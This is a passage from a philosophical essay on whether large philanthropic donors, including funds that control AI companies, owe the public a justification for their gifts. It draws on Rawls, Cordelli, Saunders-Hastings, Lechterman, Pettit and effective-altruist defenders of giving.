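Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, went further and argued that the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and to individuals, a position philosophers call monism. Rawls's position is dualism, which Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, defines as the view that institutional design and personal conduct need different fundamental principles. Murphy agrees that institutions are a good way to share out the work of justice because they keep each person's burden small, but he thinks this is only a practical advantage. If he is right, a donor has the same ultimate aims as a just government, and whether she should pay for vaccines or campaign for a better tax system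 depends on which would achieve more.

Donors can only make offers, whereas a legislature can fine or imprison people who ignore it. Donors therefore fall outside Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which covers only coercive power. Their lack of direct coercion is a weaker defense against the general demand for justification, because a gift often takes effect through an institution that does coerce. If a school district accepts a donor's curriculum, the law requires children to sit through it. Courts can also hold a university to conditions that a donor attached to a gift decades ago.

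Defenders of donors can add that recipients may refuse a gift, but how much this helps depends on what other funding is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) reports an argument that enough competing philanthropists can prevent any of them from dominating the people who depend on gifts. A university with five interested funders can turn one away, while a scientist whose subject has a single funder can refuse the money only by changing her subject. Even a real power to refuse protects only the recipient, and the pupils in the school district were never offered the gift.

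A more serious weakness of Cohen's argument is that it proves too much. Parents shape their children's life chances at least as deeply as any foundation does, yet hardly anyone thinks they owe the public a defence of how they read to their children. Cohen did want an egalitarian ethos to influence everyday choices, but such an ethos is very different from a duty to give reasons to strangers.

Parents affect society through millions of separate decisions, so no one parent controls the result, but a large foundation's board may settle a matter in one meeting. Harding (2023), in *Philanthropy, Justice and Law*, lists four ways philanthropy might conflict with justice: uncoordinated gifts may produce a bad distribution, donors may discriminate, the rich may gain too much political power, and giving may express unequal relations between citizens. The first problem comes from the combined effect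 of many gifts, and Rawls rightly left it to institutions. The other three can arise from one donor's choices, and when they do, it is reasonable to expect that donor to answer for them.

### Donors who do the state's work

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, offers a different argument in *The Privatized State* (2020). She draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that nobody may settle other people's rights by private judgement, however wise. Roughly, her argument runs as follows:

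1. Some decisions determine what people are entitled to, such as who gets a school place or how much medical care is enough.
2. Reasonable people disagree about these decisions. If a private person makes them, everyone else has to live under her will.
3. A public body can avoid this, because it acts in everyone's name, with democratic authority, and has to answer for what it does.
4. So when a state leaves such decisions to private organisations, whether companies or charities, they lack legitimacy even if the service improves.

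Cordelli (2021), in *When Philanthropy is Uncivil*, uses the pandemic as a case of donors stepping in to meet unmet needs. In May 2020, the consultancy McKinsey counted at least $10.3 billion in commitments from major donors worldwide, and praised the donors for giving faster than ever and with fewer conditions. Speed helps a hospital short of ventilators, but someone still has to decide which hospital gets them first, and on Cordelli's argument a donor has no authority to decide that for everyone.

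Cordelli's argument implies that donors who do the state's work can't meet the state's standards alone. A donor may publish her reasons, consult the parents and help the poorest children first, but none of this makes her a public authority. She can, however, treat her role as temporary. *The Duties of Private Donors*, a chapter of the same book, calls the duty to give "transitional" because public institutions should eventually take it over.

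The answer depends largely on what counts as the state's work. Basic schooling and health care clearly count, and orchestras clearly don't. Research is harder to classify. Governments fund much of it, but no citizen has a right to a particular discovery, and a donor who funds a paper on how neural networks represent language does not decide anyone's rights. A donor who funds the tests used to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release comes much closer to doing so, particularly if regulators adopt the results without running their own tests.

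These standards may also be unfair to people who help, and Buchanan and Keohane's warning about duty dumping applies here. If a billionaire who opens clinics takes on the obligations of a health ministry, while one who buys a yacht takes on none, the standard penalizes the more useful of the two. Cordelli can reply that the yacht's owner has obligations too, because he already owes part of that money to the poor, but that reply depends on her separate argument about unjust holdings.

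### The public's share of the gift

The argument from tax relief looks simpler. When a donor deducts a gift, the Treasury collects less, and other people pay more tax or receive fewer services. In the example from the first section, the public bore $58.1 million of a $100 million gift. Anyone who spends public money should account to the public for how they spend it, so the founder should account for her choice of cause.

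Tax relief also benefits high earners most. A $1,000 cash gift can save an American in the top bracket $350 in federal income tax, but someone in the 12% bracket only $120. High earners support different causes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2005 figures showing that they gave a much smaller share of their donations to religious and basic-needs organisations than households in general did.

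Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel considered a defence of the charitable tax deduction in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). The defence assumes that a community has a collective responsibility to relieve the worst poverty. People disagree about what this responsibility requires and which agencies meet it best, so subsidising each person's choice of agency might work better than leaving every decision to the government. But Murphy and Nagel pointed out that the American deduction doesn't match this defence, because it also covers gifts to cultural and educational organisations that do nothing about poverty.

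The same book undermines the simple version of the argument. Murphy and Nagel deny that people have a moral claim to their pre-tax income, because nobody could earn it without the laws of property and contract, and taxes pay for the government that enforces those laws. Murphy reads Rawls as also judging contract, property, taxes and transfers together, as one structure. If so, George Soros was wrong to say that the money was simply his, but the employee who answered that half of it belonged in the Treasury was not quite right either. He measured the public's share by what Soros would have owed without the deduction, and there is no reason to treat the tax code without the deduction as the correct one.

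Libertarians object that the money was the donor's all along, so a government that taxes her less has given her nothing. This is a reply to the claim that she is spending public money, but it doesn't justify keeping the deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the libertarian position suggests the state should not subsidise giving at all, because doing so interferes with some people's liberty for the benefit of others.

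Tax relief is a good reason for a legislature to justify its rules on deductions, including to people too poor to benefit from them. It is a weaker reason for each donor to justify each gift. Homeowners who deduct their mortgage interest don't owe the public an explanation of how they use their homes. Basing a donor's duty to explain on tax relief would also reward secrecy. A donor who puts $1 billion into a philanthropic LLC gets no deduction for doing so, and would owe the public less explanation than a donor who gave $1 billion to a foundation that files a public return. Tax relief also wouldn't explain the opposition to Rockefeller's charter, which came before the charitable deduction.

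### Wealth that donors may not fully own

Cordelli's other argument, in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016), concerns where the money came from. Cordelli thinks the usual philosophical view of giving is wrong about wealthy donors. That view treats giving as a matter of charity, which lets people choose whom to help, rather than justice, which requires them to give particular people their due.

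Cordelli accepts that under just institutions, people who have paid their fair share of tax own what is left and can give it to whomever they like. Where governments fail to provide what justice requires, it is unclear whether the money is rightfully theirs. The rich also gain from that failure. They pay less tax than a just system would charge, and cuts to public services don't hurt them because they can buy private schooling and health care. The poor lose goods they had a right to. Cordelli concludes that the rich owe them compensation, and that philanthropy should mainly provide this until institutions improve, so donors are not free to give however they like.

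She adds that wealthy citizens may be liable even if they gained nothing, since democratic governments act in their citizens' name. This argument is weaker because it applies to every citizen, including the people who lost their clinic, while the argument from benefit applies specifically to the rich.

If she is right, donors should not let their personal interests influence their giving. They should bring their fellow citizens as close as they can to having enough, starting with goods that can't wait, such as primary education and maternal care. Governments would also have to tie tax relief to these purposes. Kant made a related point in 1797, when he asked whether a rich man's help deserves to be called beneficence at all if an unjust government made him rich and others needy.

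Suppose a founder has $10 billion, but just laws would have left her with $6 billion. She gives $3 billion to an opera house and a university. On Cordelli's account, she still owes the full $4 billion difference, even though she is extremely generous by ordinary standards, because both gifts came out of the $6 billion that was hers to spend. If she had given the $3 billion to clinics for the poor instead, she would owe only $1 billion.

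But nobody knows the $6 billion figure. Economists can't agree on the effects of existing taxes, let alone on what a founder would have earned under a just system that has never existed. Cordelli might answer that doubt about the donor's title to the money is enough to undermine the donor's confident claim to discretion over it. But the donor may still own some of the money even if we doubt that she owns all of it.

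Cordelli does not think that the poor should direct the payments. She writes that creditors don't generally get to choose the currency in which someone repays them. Actual debts tend to be stricter, since someone who lent dollars can refuse repayment in goods. Still, her argument gives the worst-off a claim to the money without necessarily giving them a say in how donors spend it. The argument is also mostly about fellow citizens, so an American donor who owes a debt to poor Americans can't repay it by buying malaria nets for Congo, even if the nets would save far more lives. Nor can she repay it by funding research to prevent a global catastrophe, except insofar as the research protects the people she owes.

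Nozick rejects the argument's starting point. He holds that ownership includes the right to give, and that theories based only on who should receive things leave out the giver. On his view, if Wilt Chamberlain's fans may give him their quarters, he may give the resulting $250,000 to any cause he likes.

But Nozick's theory protects only holdings with a just history. He accepted that past theft, fraud and enslavement call for rectification, and suggested that a rough way to do this might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. So he and Cordelli disagree more about which holdings are unjust than about whether donors may keep unjust holdings. For Nozick, paying too little tax would not make a holding unjust, because he thought taxing earnings to redistribute them was itself a wrong.

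A donor's right to give is narrower than donors sometimes suppose. It stops the state from seizing or redirecting a gift, but it does not by itself excuse the donor from explaining it. Similarly, a newspaper's owner has the right to print what he likes, but his readers can reasonably expect him to defend it.

A reader who commented below Cordelli's essay objected that donors will give less if anyone else controls their choices. This is probably true, and a government has to take it into account when it writes the rules. The argument is less convincing when a donor makes it, because she is the one who decides to give less. Cohen compared this kind of reasoning to a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, and that this child will be returned only if the parents pay, so they should pay. The donor is in a similar position if Cordelli is right that she owes the money,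 but the comparison is unfair if the money is rightfully hers.

### What a general duty would do to pluralism

Applied strictly, each of these arguments could cover gifts that almost nobody wants to regulate. A Catholic who supports a monastery can't justify the gift to an atheist in terms the atheist accepts, and Rawls never thought she should have to. Associations exist partly so that people can pursue purposes their neighbours don't share. If every donor needed reasons acceptable to everyone, unpopular religions and obscure sciences would struggle to find money, and foundations would probably move towards causes that nobody objects to.

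This is a very good objection to a duty that covers all gifts. It is much less convincing as a defence of a donor who dominates a field, because the value of pluralism lies in having many sources of support. If one foundation replaces a town's twenty small arts funders and applies its founder's taste, the town loses most of that value, even though every gift is still voluntary.

### AI systems, their funders and their owners

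The arguments so far would apply equally to donors who paid for canals. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) gives a reason to think AI is different. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that the basic structure has always combined people with technology. A criminal court, for example, consists of judges, rules and, increasingly, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Similar systems influence who receives welfare, who can borrow and who sees which job advertisement.

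He then applies two tests from Rawls. The first is whether a practice helps to maintain "background justice", which means stopping many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. Credit scoring passes this test because it turns a person's past choices into her future opportunities. It can also help to cause the defaults it predicts, since a borrower labelled as a risk pays more for her loan and becomes more likely to default. The second test is whether a practice has a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances, as a system that can end someone's food benefits plainly does.

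Gabriel concludes that principles of justice apply to AI systems used in such settings. An organisation's private goals are not enough to justify using the systems there. Developers and deployers must test them first and explain their performance in non-technical language, and the systems must also work for the worst-off. He does not claim that all AI belongs to the basic structure. A general-purpose model might write limericks for one customer and screen welfare claims for another, and his argument would cover only the second use.

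*Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects to this use of Rawls because his principles concern the basic structure of an ideal society. Researchers who appeal to them still lack principles for how individuals should act in the actual one. Gabriel has a partial answer. The duties to test and explain rest on what citizens need to judge the institutions that govern them, so developers can have those duties without having to apply the difference principle to everything they do.

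In the 2010s the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the Public Safety Assessment, a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Kentucky and New Jersey adopted it statewide. A defendant who stays in jail partly because of her score should complain first to the court that used it, but she can also reasonably ask the foundation for an explanation, since it decided which factors the score would count.

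A foundation that pays for a paper on why image classifiers fail has much less direct influence on anyone's bail hearing. A company would first have to build a product from the paper and a court would have to buy it, and either could decide not to. Gabriel's argument therefore applies to funders roughly to the extent that their money controls what developers build and institutions use. A single grant rarely controls either, but a funder that supports most of the people in a field has more control because it influences which methods companies and regulators can choose from.

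A fund that controls an AI company is in a different position again, because it is an owner. Scholars dispute whether Rawls's theory applies to owners. Abraham Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, argued that the corporation is not part of the basic structure, so the theory can't guide how companies govern themselves. He thought this exposed a weakness in Rawls's theory. *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, an introduction to the debate, notes that his conclusion should worry Rawlsians more than it worries business ethicists.

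One reason for not applying these standards to companies is that employees can resign, whereas citizens can't easily leave a state. *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016) replies that this difference doesn't settle whether the standards apply. The reply seems even stronger for AI, because most of the people a powerful system affects may never have worked for the company or bought anything from it, so they would have no job to resign from.

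The philosopher Brian Berkey has asked whether it matters if corporations are part of the basic structure. For donors, it may matter less than the dispute suggests, because company law, charity law and the tax code are part of the basic structure on anyone's reading. A state therefore has to justify to its worst-off citizens the rules that let a private fund control an AI company, even if the fund's own decisions are exempt. But a state that fails to write good rules leaves the fund with more power, and it would be odd if the fund could then use the bad rules to excuse its own decisions.

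### How much each donor owes

The duty to justify a gift is best treated as a matter of degree. Four features strengthen it, though not equally.

A donor's size matters mainly relative to total spending in its field. A $10 billion foundation that pays out 5% spends $500 million a year. That is about 1% of what the National Institutes of Health spends, so it would be a small share of American medical research funding. It would be a very large share of AI safety research funding, since Coefficient Giving spends only about twice as much across all its causes.

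A lack of alternatives matters more because it removes people's main protection against a bad decision. If a donor is the only source of something people need, no one can correct her by going elsewhere.

Irreversibility removes the remaining protection, the chance to change course later. It can matter even when the sums are small. A $10,000 gift might pay for releasing mosquitoes that carry a gene designed to spread through the wild population, and the donor would owe the neighbours far more than an explanation afterwards.

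Public subsidy adds the least to the case for applying these standards to private donors. The amount depends too much on a donor's tax position to be a good measure of her power, and the legislature that granted the subsidy owes most of the explanation for it.

| | $10,000 donor | $10 billion foundation | Fund that controls an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Negligible in nearly every field | About $500 million a year at a 5% payout, which can dominate a small field | Can influence whole industries |
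| Alternatives for the people affected | Many | Depends on the field | Few, and outsiders can't opt out |
| Reversibility | Nearly always reversible | Usually reversible, but slowly | Possibly irreversible |
| Public subsidy | At most $3,500 of income tax on a cash gift | Often large | Depends on how it acquired the shares |

A donor who gives $10,000 normally owes the public no justification. She can support a monastery or an AI safety laboratory for reasons that nobody else shares. If part of her income is unjust, a better tax system would be a fairer way to recover it than an inquiry into her gifts.

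The foundation's obligations depend on the programme. For its grants to medical researchers, who have many other places to apply, a list of grants and a short statement of purpose might be enough. Where it funds most of a field, it should explain its priorities in terms that people who reject its founder's philosophy could still accept, and give outsiders enough information to challenge those priorities. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions is a reasonable model, because they designed it for bodies that have power over people without being governments. If the foundation runs clinics that poor families can't do without, it also owes those families what a decent public service would owe them, and a plan for handing the clinics over.

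But the foundation doesn't have to show that every grant satisfies the difference principle, because that principle compares whole systems of institutions and a foundation controls only a small part of one. The value of its assets isn't decisive either. A fund with a 2% stake in a trillion-dollar AI company would have $20 billion, twice as much as the foundation, but very little say over what the company builds.

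A fund that controls a company owes nearly the same justification as a state. It can't claim that it is merely making an offer, because the company's decisions affect people who never received one. It also can't rely on Nozick's right to give, since running a company is not a gift. Unlike a state, the fund has no police, and governments can still regulate it. The better they regulate it, the less the fund has to justify by itself.

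Suppose such a fund makes the company delay a product in order to halve a small risk of catastrophe. The delay resembles policy C in the previous section, which gave the bottom group almost nothing it could expect to notice. If the product would have brought cheap medical advice to people with no doctor, they have a serious complaint about the delay. The fund would have to tell them how large it thinks the risk is, how it arrived at that figure, and why its estimate justifies making them wait.

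## Can large-scale giving be wrong even when it does good?

Even if the fund publishes a sound estimate of the risk and the delay turns out to be wise, one of the people who went without medical advice could still ask why the fund got to decide. She would still object that a few people decided something that concerned everyone, and could do so only because of their wealth.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist at Ohio State University, accepts that donors often mean well and that their gifts sometimes save lives. But she thinks large gifts can damage the equal relationships that citizens of a democracy should have, because donors can turn wealth into control over public matters and treat the people they help as unable to judge for themselves.

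### Control over public matters

American political scientists have long worried about self-interested rich people who buy influence over elected officials. In *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018), Saunders-Hastings extends the worry to donors with public-spirited motives who may never approach an official. In her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she writes that the wealthy don't need to corrupt a political process if they are "able to bypass it altogether" (quoted in Reckhow's 2023 review).

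Her main example is schools. In an interview on the Examining Ethics podcast (*Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she described how the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools. But voters can't remove Bill Gates the way they can remove a governor, so they lost some control over what their schools would do. Many large donors want to influence policy. *Policy Plutocrats* (2016), a study of almost 200 leading philanthropists, found that more than half had serious policy aims.

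In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), the political philosopher Ted Lechterman makes the related argument that major social outcomes are fully legitimate only if they come from decisions that citizens have authorised together. He explains in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it* (2022) that this matters most for the goods people need to be free and equal citizens, such as poverty relief, basic education and police protection. If donors provide these, citizens' vital interests depend on people they did not choose and can't hold to account, however good the service is.

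Outside that core, Lechterman favours private giving. Majorities won't pay for everything that minorities value in art, religion or sport, and civic groups that criticise the government shouldn't depend on it for money. His view therefore oddly implies that an opera house is a more suitable object of philanthropy than a soup kitchen. He would not ban the soup kitchen, since a ban could be worse than the problem, but like Cordelli he thinks donors should treat such work as temporary.

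The two theorists reviewed each other's books in 2023, and each found a gap in the other's account of what counts as public. Saunders-Hastings, reviewing *The Tyranny of Generosity*, asked whether a donor may buy a school the newest textbooks but not its buses. Lechterman conceded that he would have to judge services one at a time rather than by sector. He pointed out that she hardly says what counts as public. American voters could have elected people who would spend more on schools, so perhaps they have chosen to leave part of school funding to donors.

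She answered that people can't draw the line before they have argued about it. The name on a gallery is usually a private matter, but it became a public one when the name was Sackler, the family whose company sold the opioid OxyContin. Communities also object to what donors do in their schools and hospitals, and she is right that a national election doesn't settle those objections, because voters who elect a president have not approved a foundation's plans for their local school. But her answer gives little help to a donor who wants to know in advance whether a gift needs public approval, and a loud enough group could make almost any gift a public matter.

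### Donors who think they know best

Saunders-Hastings's second charge is paternalism. She calls a donor paternalistic if the donor tries to shape people's choices in a way that expresses the judgement that they choose less well for themselves than the donor would. Philosophers often limit paternalism to coercion, which would exempt most gifts, because a gift usually adds an option. Saunders-Hastings thinks an extra option can still be demeaning. One of her examples is a scholarship for students who agree not to drink, to keep a curfew and to have no guests in their rooms. A student who turns it down is no worse off, but the offer still implies that she can't run her own life.

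Gifts in kind often express the same distrust. But someone who sends vaccines to a country that has none isn't doubting anyone's judgement, because the people there couldn't buy them with cash. Saunders-Hastings admires GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households by mobile phone and lets them decide how to spend it.

Boesch (2024), in a review of *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, doubts that the scholarship is necessarily insulting. He imagines a donor who funds places at one college because of its strong liberal arts curriculum, believing that students can see the value of such an education only after they have had one. The gift seems perfectly respectful, and a donor might sincerely believe the same about sobriety and curfews. Boesch adds that people should give from their own commitments, and that a donor who ignored hers would be alienated from her own actions.

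He is right that a donor doesn't insult anyone by having a view of the good life. But a liberal arts student who rejects the donor's view can still graduate thinking her education was a waste of time, while the other student loses her scholarship if she is caught with a beer. Paternalism seems to lie mostly in this continuing supervision, so conditions that a recipient must keep satisfying deserve more suspicion than a donor's initial choice of what to fund.

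### Living at a donor's mercy

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argued that the wrong lies in dependence. On his account, one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if she never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, still depends on the master's permission to live as he chooses.

Pettit applied this to charity in a 1997 passage that Taylor quotes in *Donation without Domination* (2018). Someone who desperately needs a rich benefactor's help is a "dominated supplicant", because he will put up with petty interference and do whatever it takes to placate the benefactor. Others, including Blunt in *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination* (2022), have since applied the idea to particular donors.

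Pettit's argument applies to kind masters as well as selfish ones. In *Law & Liberty*, a reviewer of Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* objected that generosity can't be tyrannical, because Aristotle's tyrant enriches himself at his subjects' expense. That is a fair objection to the book's title, but it doesn't answer Pettit's argument.

Taylor gives the example of Pullman, Illinois, a town that the railway-carriage manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers in the early 1880s. Residents had indoor plumbing, gas, smallpox vaccinations, free schooling up to the eighth grade, and a park with an artificial lake, which was far better than most working families could expect. Pullman also banned alcohol, had homes inspected for cleanliness, and restricted speech and the press. He allowed only one church, which he owned, and set its rent so high that it usually stood empty. He kept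 other charities out of the town so that nobody could escape his supervision by turning to them.

Taylor thinks Pullman could do this only because he had no rivals. Taylor also shares the view from the previous section that enough competing donors would prevent domination. Pettit came close to agreeing in 2012, when he allowed that people might avoid domination if they had so many benefactors that they depended on none in particular.

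### One funder and a small field

A hypothetical case shows that one objection can apply where another does not. In a field of 50 researchers, one donor supports 40 with one-year grants of $200,000 each, or $8 million a year. She never suggests a topic, asks to see a draft or complains about a result. She could stop funding them at any time, and no other donor is ready to replace her.

On Pettit's account, the donor doesn't obviously have any power to interfere, because declining to give someone money isn't normally interference. But she can also stop giving in response to something a researcher does. A researcher thinking of publishing a paper that would embarrass her can do so and keep their salary only if she lets it pass, and she would face no penalty for changing her mind. That gives her enough power to dominate researchers in their choices about research, though much less than Pullman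 had, because most of them could earn a living in another field.

Whether a donor has undue influence over research depends on the subject. Hardly anyone outside the field has a stake in which medieval sagas get studied, but a donor who funds research on lead in drinking water helps to decide what regulators will know. She exerts much of this influence when she chooses the field and the researchers, before she could interfere with anyone's work. Researchers may also drift towards topics they think she likes, even if she never mentions them. Lechterman would be content for a donor to fund the study of sagas, but would want public money and oversight for research that determines whether people have safe water.

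The donor is not being paternalistic, because she leaves the researchers alone. She would be if she kept the grants short because she thought the researchers would otherwise stop working.

| Case | Influence over a public matter | Demeaning attitude | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor funds most saga research and never interferes | Slight | None | High |
| One donor funds most research on lead in water and never interferes | High | None | High |
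| Ten unconnected donors fund saga research, and each forbids grantees to drink, for their own good | Slight | Present | Low |
| The donor to lead research puts the money in an irrevocable trust run by scientists | High at the start, through her choice of field and trustees | None | Low towards her, but now high towards the trustees |

Having ten donors removes the dependence only if they decide separately. Taylor treats benefactors who coordinate as a single benefactor, and ten donors who all follow one adviser's recommendations would leave the researchers about as dependent as one donor would.

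Competition also doesn't help people outside the deal, such as pupils who must follow a donor's curriculum. Saunders-Hastings makes a similar point about giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and vote on where to send it. She calls them "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies, because the members treat each other as equals while the people they affect have no vote. Lechterman thinks recent calls to democratise artificial intelligence are similarly confused, since wider access and more public input can leave fundamentally undemocratic conditions in place.

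### The case for giving anyway

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes, and Singer saw no moral difference between that child and one starving far away. He later became a prominent supporter of effective altruism. *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2020) describes the movement, in a definition Singer endorses, as using evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to improve the world.

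Singer is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. On this view, unequal influence counts against a gift only if it makes lives go worse. A rescuer who is stronger and richer than everyone else at the pond should still pull the drowning child out. But Singer's view does not allow donors to fund whatever they like. A billionaire who builds an opera house while children die of malaria has done something wrong, and the size of the gift makes it worse.

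Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, applied this kind of reasoning to the critics in *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He estimates that the Gates Foundation has saved perhaps ten million lives. If Jeff Bezos saw how people treat Gates and decided to raise his warehouse workers' pay by $4 an hour instead of becoming a philanthropist, Alexander argues, the critics would have secured the raise but lost the chance to save another ten million lives. He thinks they should criticize billionaires for their yachts and mansions rather than their gifts.

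He also thinks the power is much smaller than critics suppose. In 2019, American billionaires were giving about $10 billion a year, while the federal government was spending $4 trillion, 400 times as much. The cost overrun on California's high-speed railway was about $40 billion, equal to four years of that giving. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* compares the $16 billion given by the top 50 donors in 2024 with a federal budget of almost $7 trillion, a ratio of a little over 400.

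Alexander also argues that an extra dollar does more good when donors spend it than when the government does. He estimates that about a quarter of billionaires' giving goes to global health and development, compared with 0.9% of the federal budget. When President Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, private donors kept the field going. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, have paid to help poor defendants make bail, and Alexander doubts that the same money would have helped anyone out of jail if it had gone to the Treasury.

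Alexander's arguments about lives and marginal spending are good, but his comparison of budgets is weak. He reports that in 2017 the Hewlett Foundation pledged $600 million for work on climate change, almost twice what he calculates the federal government spent in a year on programmes mainly about climate. The pledge covered five years, so the foundation's yearly spending was closer to a third of the government's. Even so, one board was paying for a large share of the work on a problem that affects everyone. Alexander takes the comparison as proof that the government neglects climate change, but it is also another case where national totals are a poor measure of a donor's power.

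The evidence that criticism discourages giving is also thin. Alexander looked at 25 prominent tweets about each of several gifts. Nineteen of the tweets about Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million for schools in Newark were negative, compared with six of those about Gates's work on malaria. This suggests that people dislike some gifts more than others, but it does not show that anyone gave less as a result. The criticism of the Newark gift may also have had merit. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, a conservative publication not hostile to rich donors, says the money mainly raised the pay of teachers and administrators.

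Alexander's argument from popular opinion is harder for the critics to answer. In 2019, 76% of Americans approved of Gates and 19% approved of Congress, so it seems strange to call moving money from Gates to Congress democratic. But public approval doesn't give Gates the authority to decide for people, just as patients may trust a surgeon more than anyone they know and still expect her to ask before she operates. Voters also couldn't remove Gates if his approval fell to 19%.

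### Does better giving mean more politics?

Other critics say effective altruists should reform the institutions that keep people poor instead of handing out bed nets. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that this criticism is either implausible or not an objection to effective altruism. Effective altruists already have reason to fund a campaign to change the rules of world trade if it would do more good than nets. If it would do less good because it would probably fail, critics need to explain why anyone should prefer it.

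In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey borrowed the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a battlefield doctor, whom nobody blames for treating the wounded instead of working to abolish war. Berkey also finds it puzzling that someone would vote for much higher taxes to help the poor but refuse to give the same amount voluntarily, if it would do as much good. His paper adds that successful reform takes so long that it would mostly help people other than today's poor. Reformers who would leave today's poor without bed nets therefore can't claim to be doing it out of respect for them.

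This is a convincing defence of the movement's principles, but Broi (2019) argues in *Effective altruism and systemic change* that critics should look at its methods instead. Effective altruist research often assumes that each extra dollar spent on a cause achieves less than the one before. That is plausible for bed nets, but a political campaign may achieve nothing until it is large.

Berkey's defence doesn't answer the objection from equal standing, and may make it harder to answer. A donor who takes his advice will fund political reform whenever it promises more good than bed nets, and so gain more influence over public decisions. Lechterman treats this as a dilemma for effective altruists working abroad. They can try to change a poor country's institutions, which its citizens never asked them to do, or they can settle for softening the effects of bad ones.

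### Governments are unequal too

Few governments match the journalist Anand Giridharadas's description of democratic institutions as helping people "on behalf of all, and in a context of equality" (quoted in *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*). Saunders-Hastings made the same point against Lechterman, noting that powerful economic interests often capture public institutions. Her own book allows that undemocratic philanthropy may be acceptable as a "countervailing force" against something more powerful and just as undemocratic. Some donors do use their money this way, and *Policy Plutocrats* reports that they also subsidise organisations that amplify marginalised groups' voices.

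Even a perfectly equal democracy would give no vote to foreigners or to people who aren't born yet. If Congress cut malaria funding by a fair majority vote, the children who lost their bed nets would have had no say. A donor who steps in may be the only person acting for them.

A donor who gives to people abroad or to future generations acts for them without their permission. Abroad, she can reduce this problem by sending cash, asking people what they want, or working through local institutions that answer to them. Future people can't tell her anything, so she has to rely entirely on her own view of their interests. Their lack of a vote is a good reason for somebody to spend money on them, but a much weaker reason for one donor to decide how.

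### When a benefit excuses the power behind it

The good a donor does excuses her power over people if she couldn't have done it with much less power. If she could have, the good at best compensates them for power she didn't need to use. Pullman's workers were better off with the plumbing and vaccinations he provided, but he could have provided both without keeping other churches out of the town. A foundation that buys vaccines, however, can't avoid some control, because it has to choose which ones to buy.

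Compensation also has to reach the people who lost something. If a foundation distributes nets in Zambia and uses its grants to steer schools in Ohio, the nets don't compensate parents in Ohio. The foundation can usually distribute the nets without steering the schools. If it did have to choose, someone like Singer could say that the Zambian children's lives outweigh the parents' complaint, and he would surely be right. Saunders-Hastings claims only that the good a donor does doesn't always outweigh the harm to democracy, not that equal standing outweighs ten million lives.

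The donor to the small field might reply that the field would not exist without her. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed a general version of this defence, which he called the nonworseness claim. If a deal leaves both sides better off, harms no outsider and has everyone's consent, making it seems no worse than making no deal. Yet a captain who rescues a drowning man only in exchange for the man's house has wronged him, even though the man would rather lose his house than his life.

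None of the 40 researchers can reasonably ask her to stop giving, but they can object to the terms. If she gave three-year grants, still totaling $8 million a year, they would be less dependent on her. She would lose some flexibility. If a tenth of the work turned out to be worthless after the first year, she would spend another $1.6 million on it, about 7% of the three-year total. She could reasonably decline if that money would otherwise save lives, but not simply because she likes being able to stop, even if nobody else would fund the work.

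The same defence, that nobody else was funding the work, holds up better at first against the charge of undue influence. If no legislature ever considered paying for research on lead in water, the donor's first grants displaced no public decision. Ten years later, legislators may be leaving the subject alone because she already funds it. If so, the absence of other funders is partly her doing, and she can't rely on it so easily. Saunders-Hastings worries about something similar in foreign aid, where donors' services can stop a government from ever becoming answerable for its own.

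The lack of an alternative does less to excuse paternalism than to excuse other wrongs in large-scale giving. A student with no other way to pay for college has more reason to accept a scholarship that imposes a curfew, but that doesn't make the curfew any more respectful.

Reckhow objects that all of this depends on donors restraining themselves. Universities and hospitals employ whole departments to court large donors, and she finds it hard to see a path forward in Saunders-Hastings's book. The Claremont reviewer similarly complains about how popular control would work, and adds that professional staff and self-perpetuating boards run most large foundations, whose founders are often long dead. That is a reasonable correction to the picture of a billionaire acting on a whim. But voters can't remove programme officers either, and depending on one leaves a researcher in much the same position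 as depending on a founder.

Restraint is particularly unreliable when the benefit is only an estimate. Anyone can count the nets a charity has delivered and check whether malaria has fallen. But a donor who says her money slightly lowers the chance of a global catastrophe can claim an expected benefit large enough to excuse almost any amount of power, and no outsider can check that claim against results. Effective altruists already accept such long shots, as Berkey notes. The donor's estimate would then be the main evidence that her power is justified, so she has more reason than most donors to let people who don't depend on her money examine it.

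## What could justify foundations in a democracy, and does the record bear it out?

Letting outsiders examine a donor's estimates would settle doubts about only one programme at a time. Rob Reich asks the more basic question of whether a democracy starting from scratch would want private foundations at all. He cautiously answers yes, provided that foundations do a particular kind of work, and their history is part of the evidence on whether they do it.

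### Why foundations look indefensible

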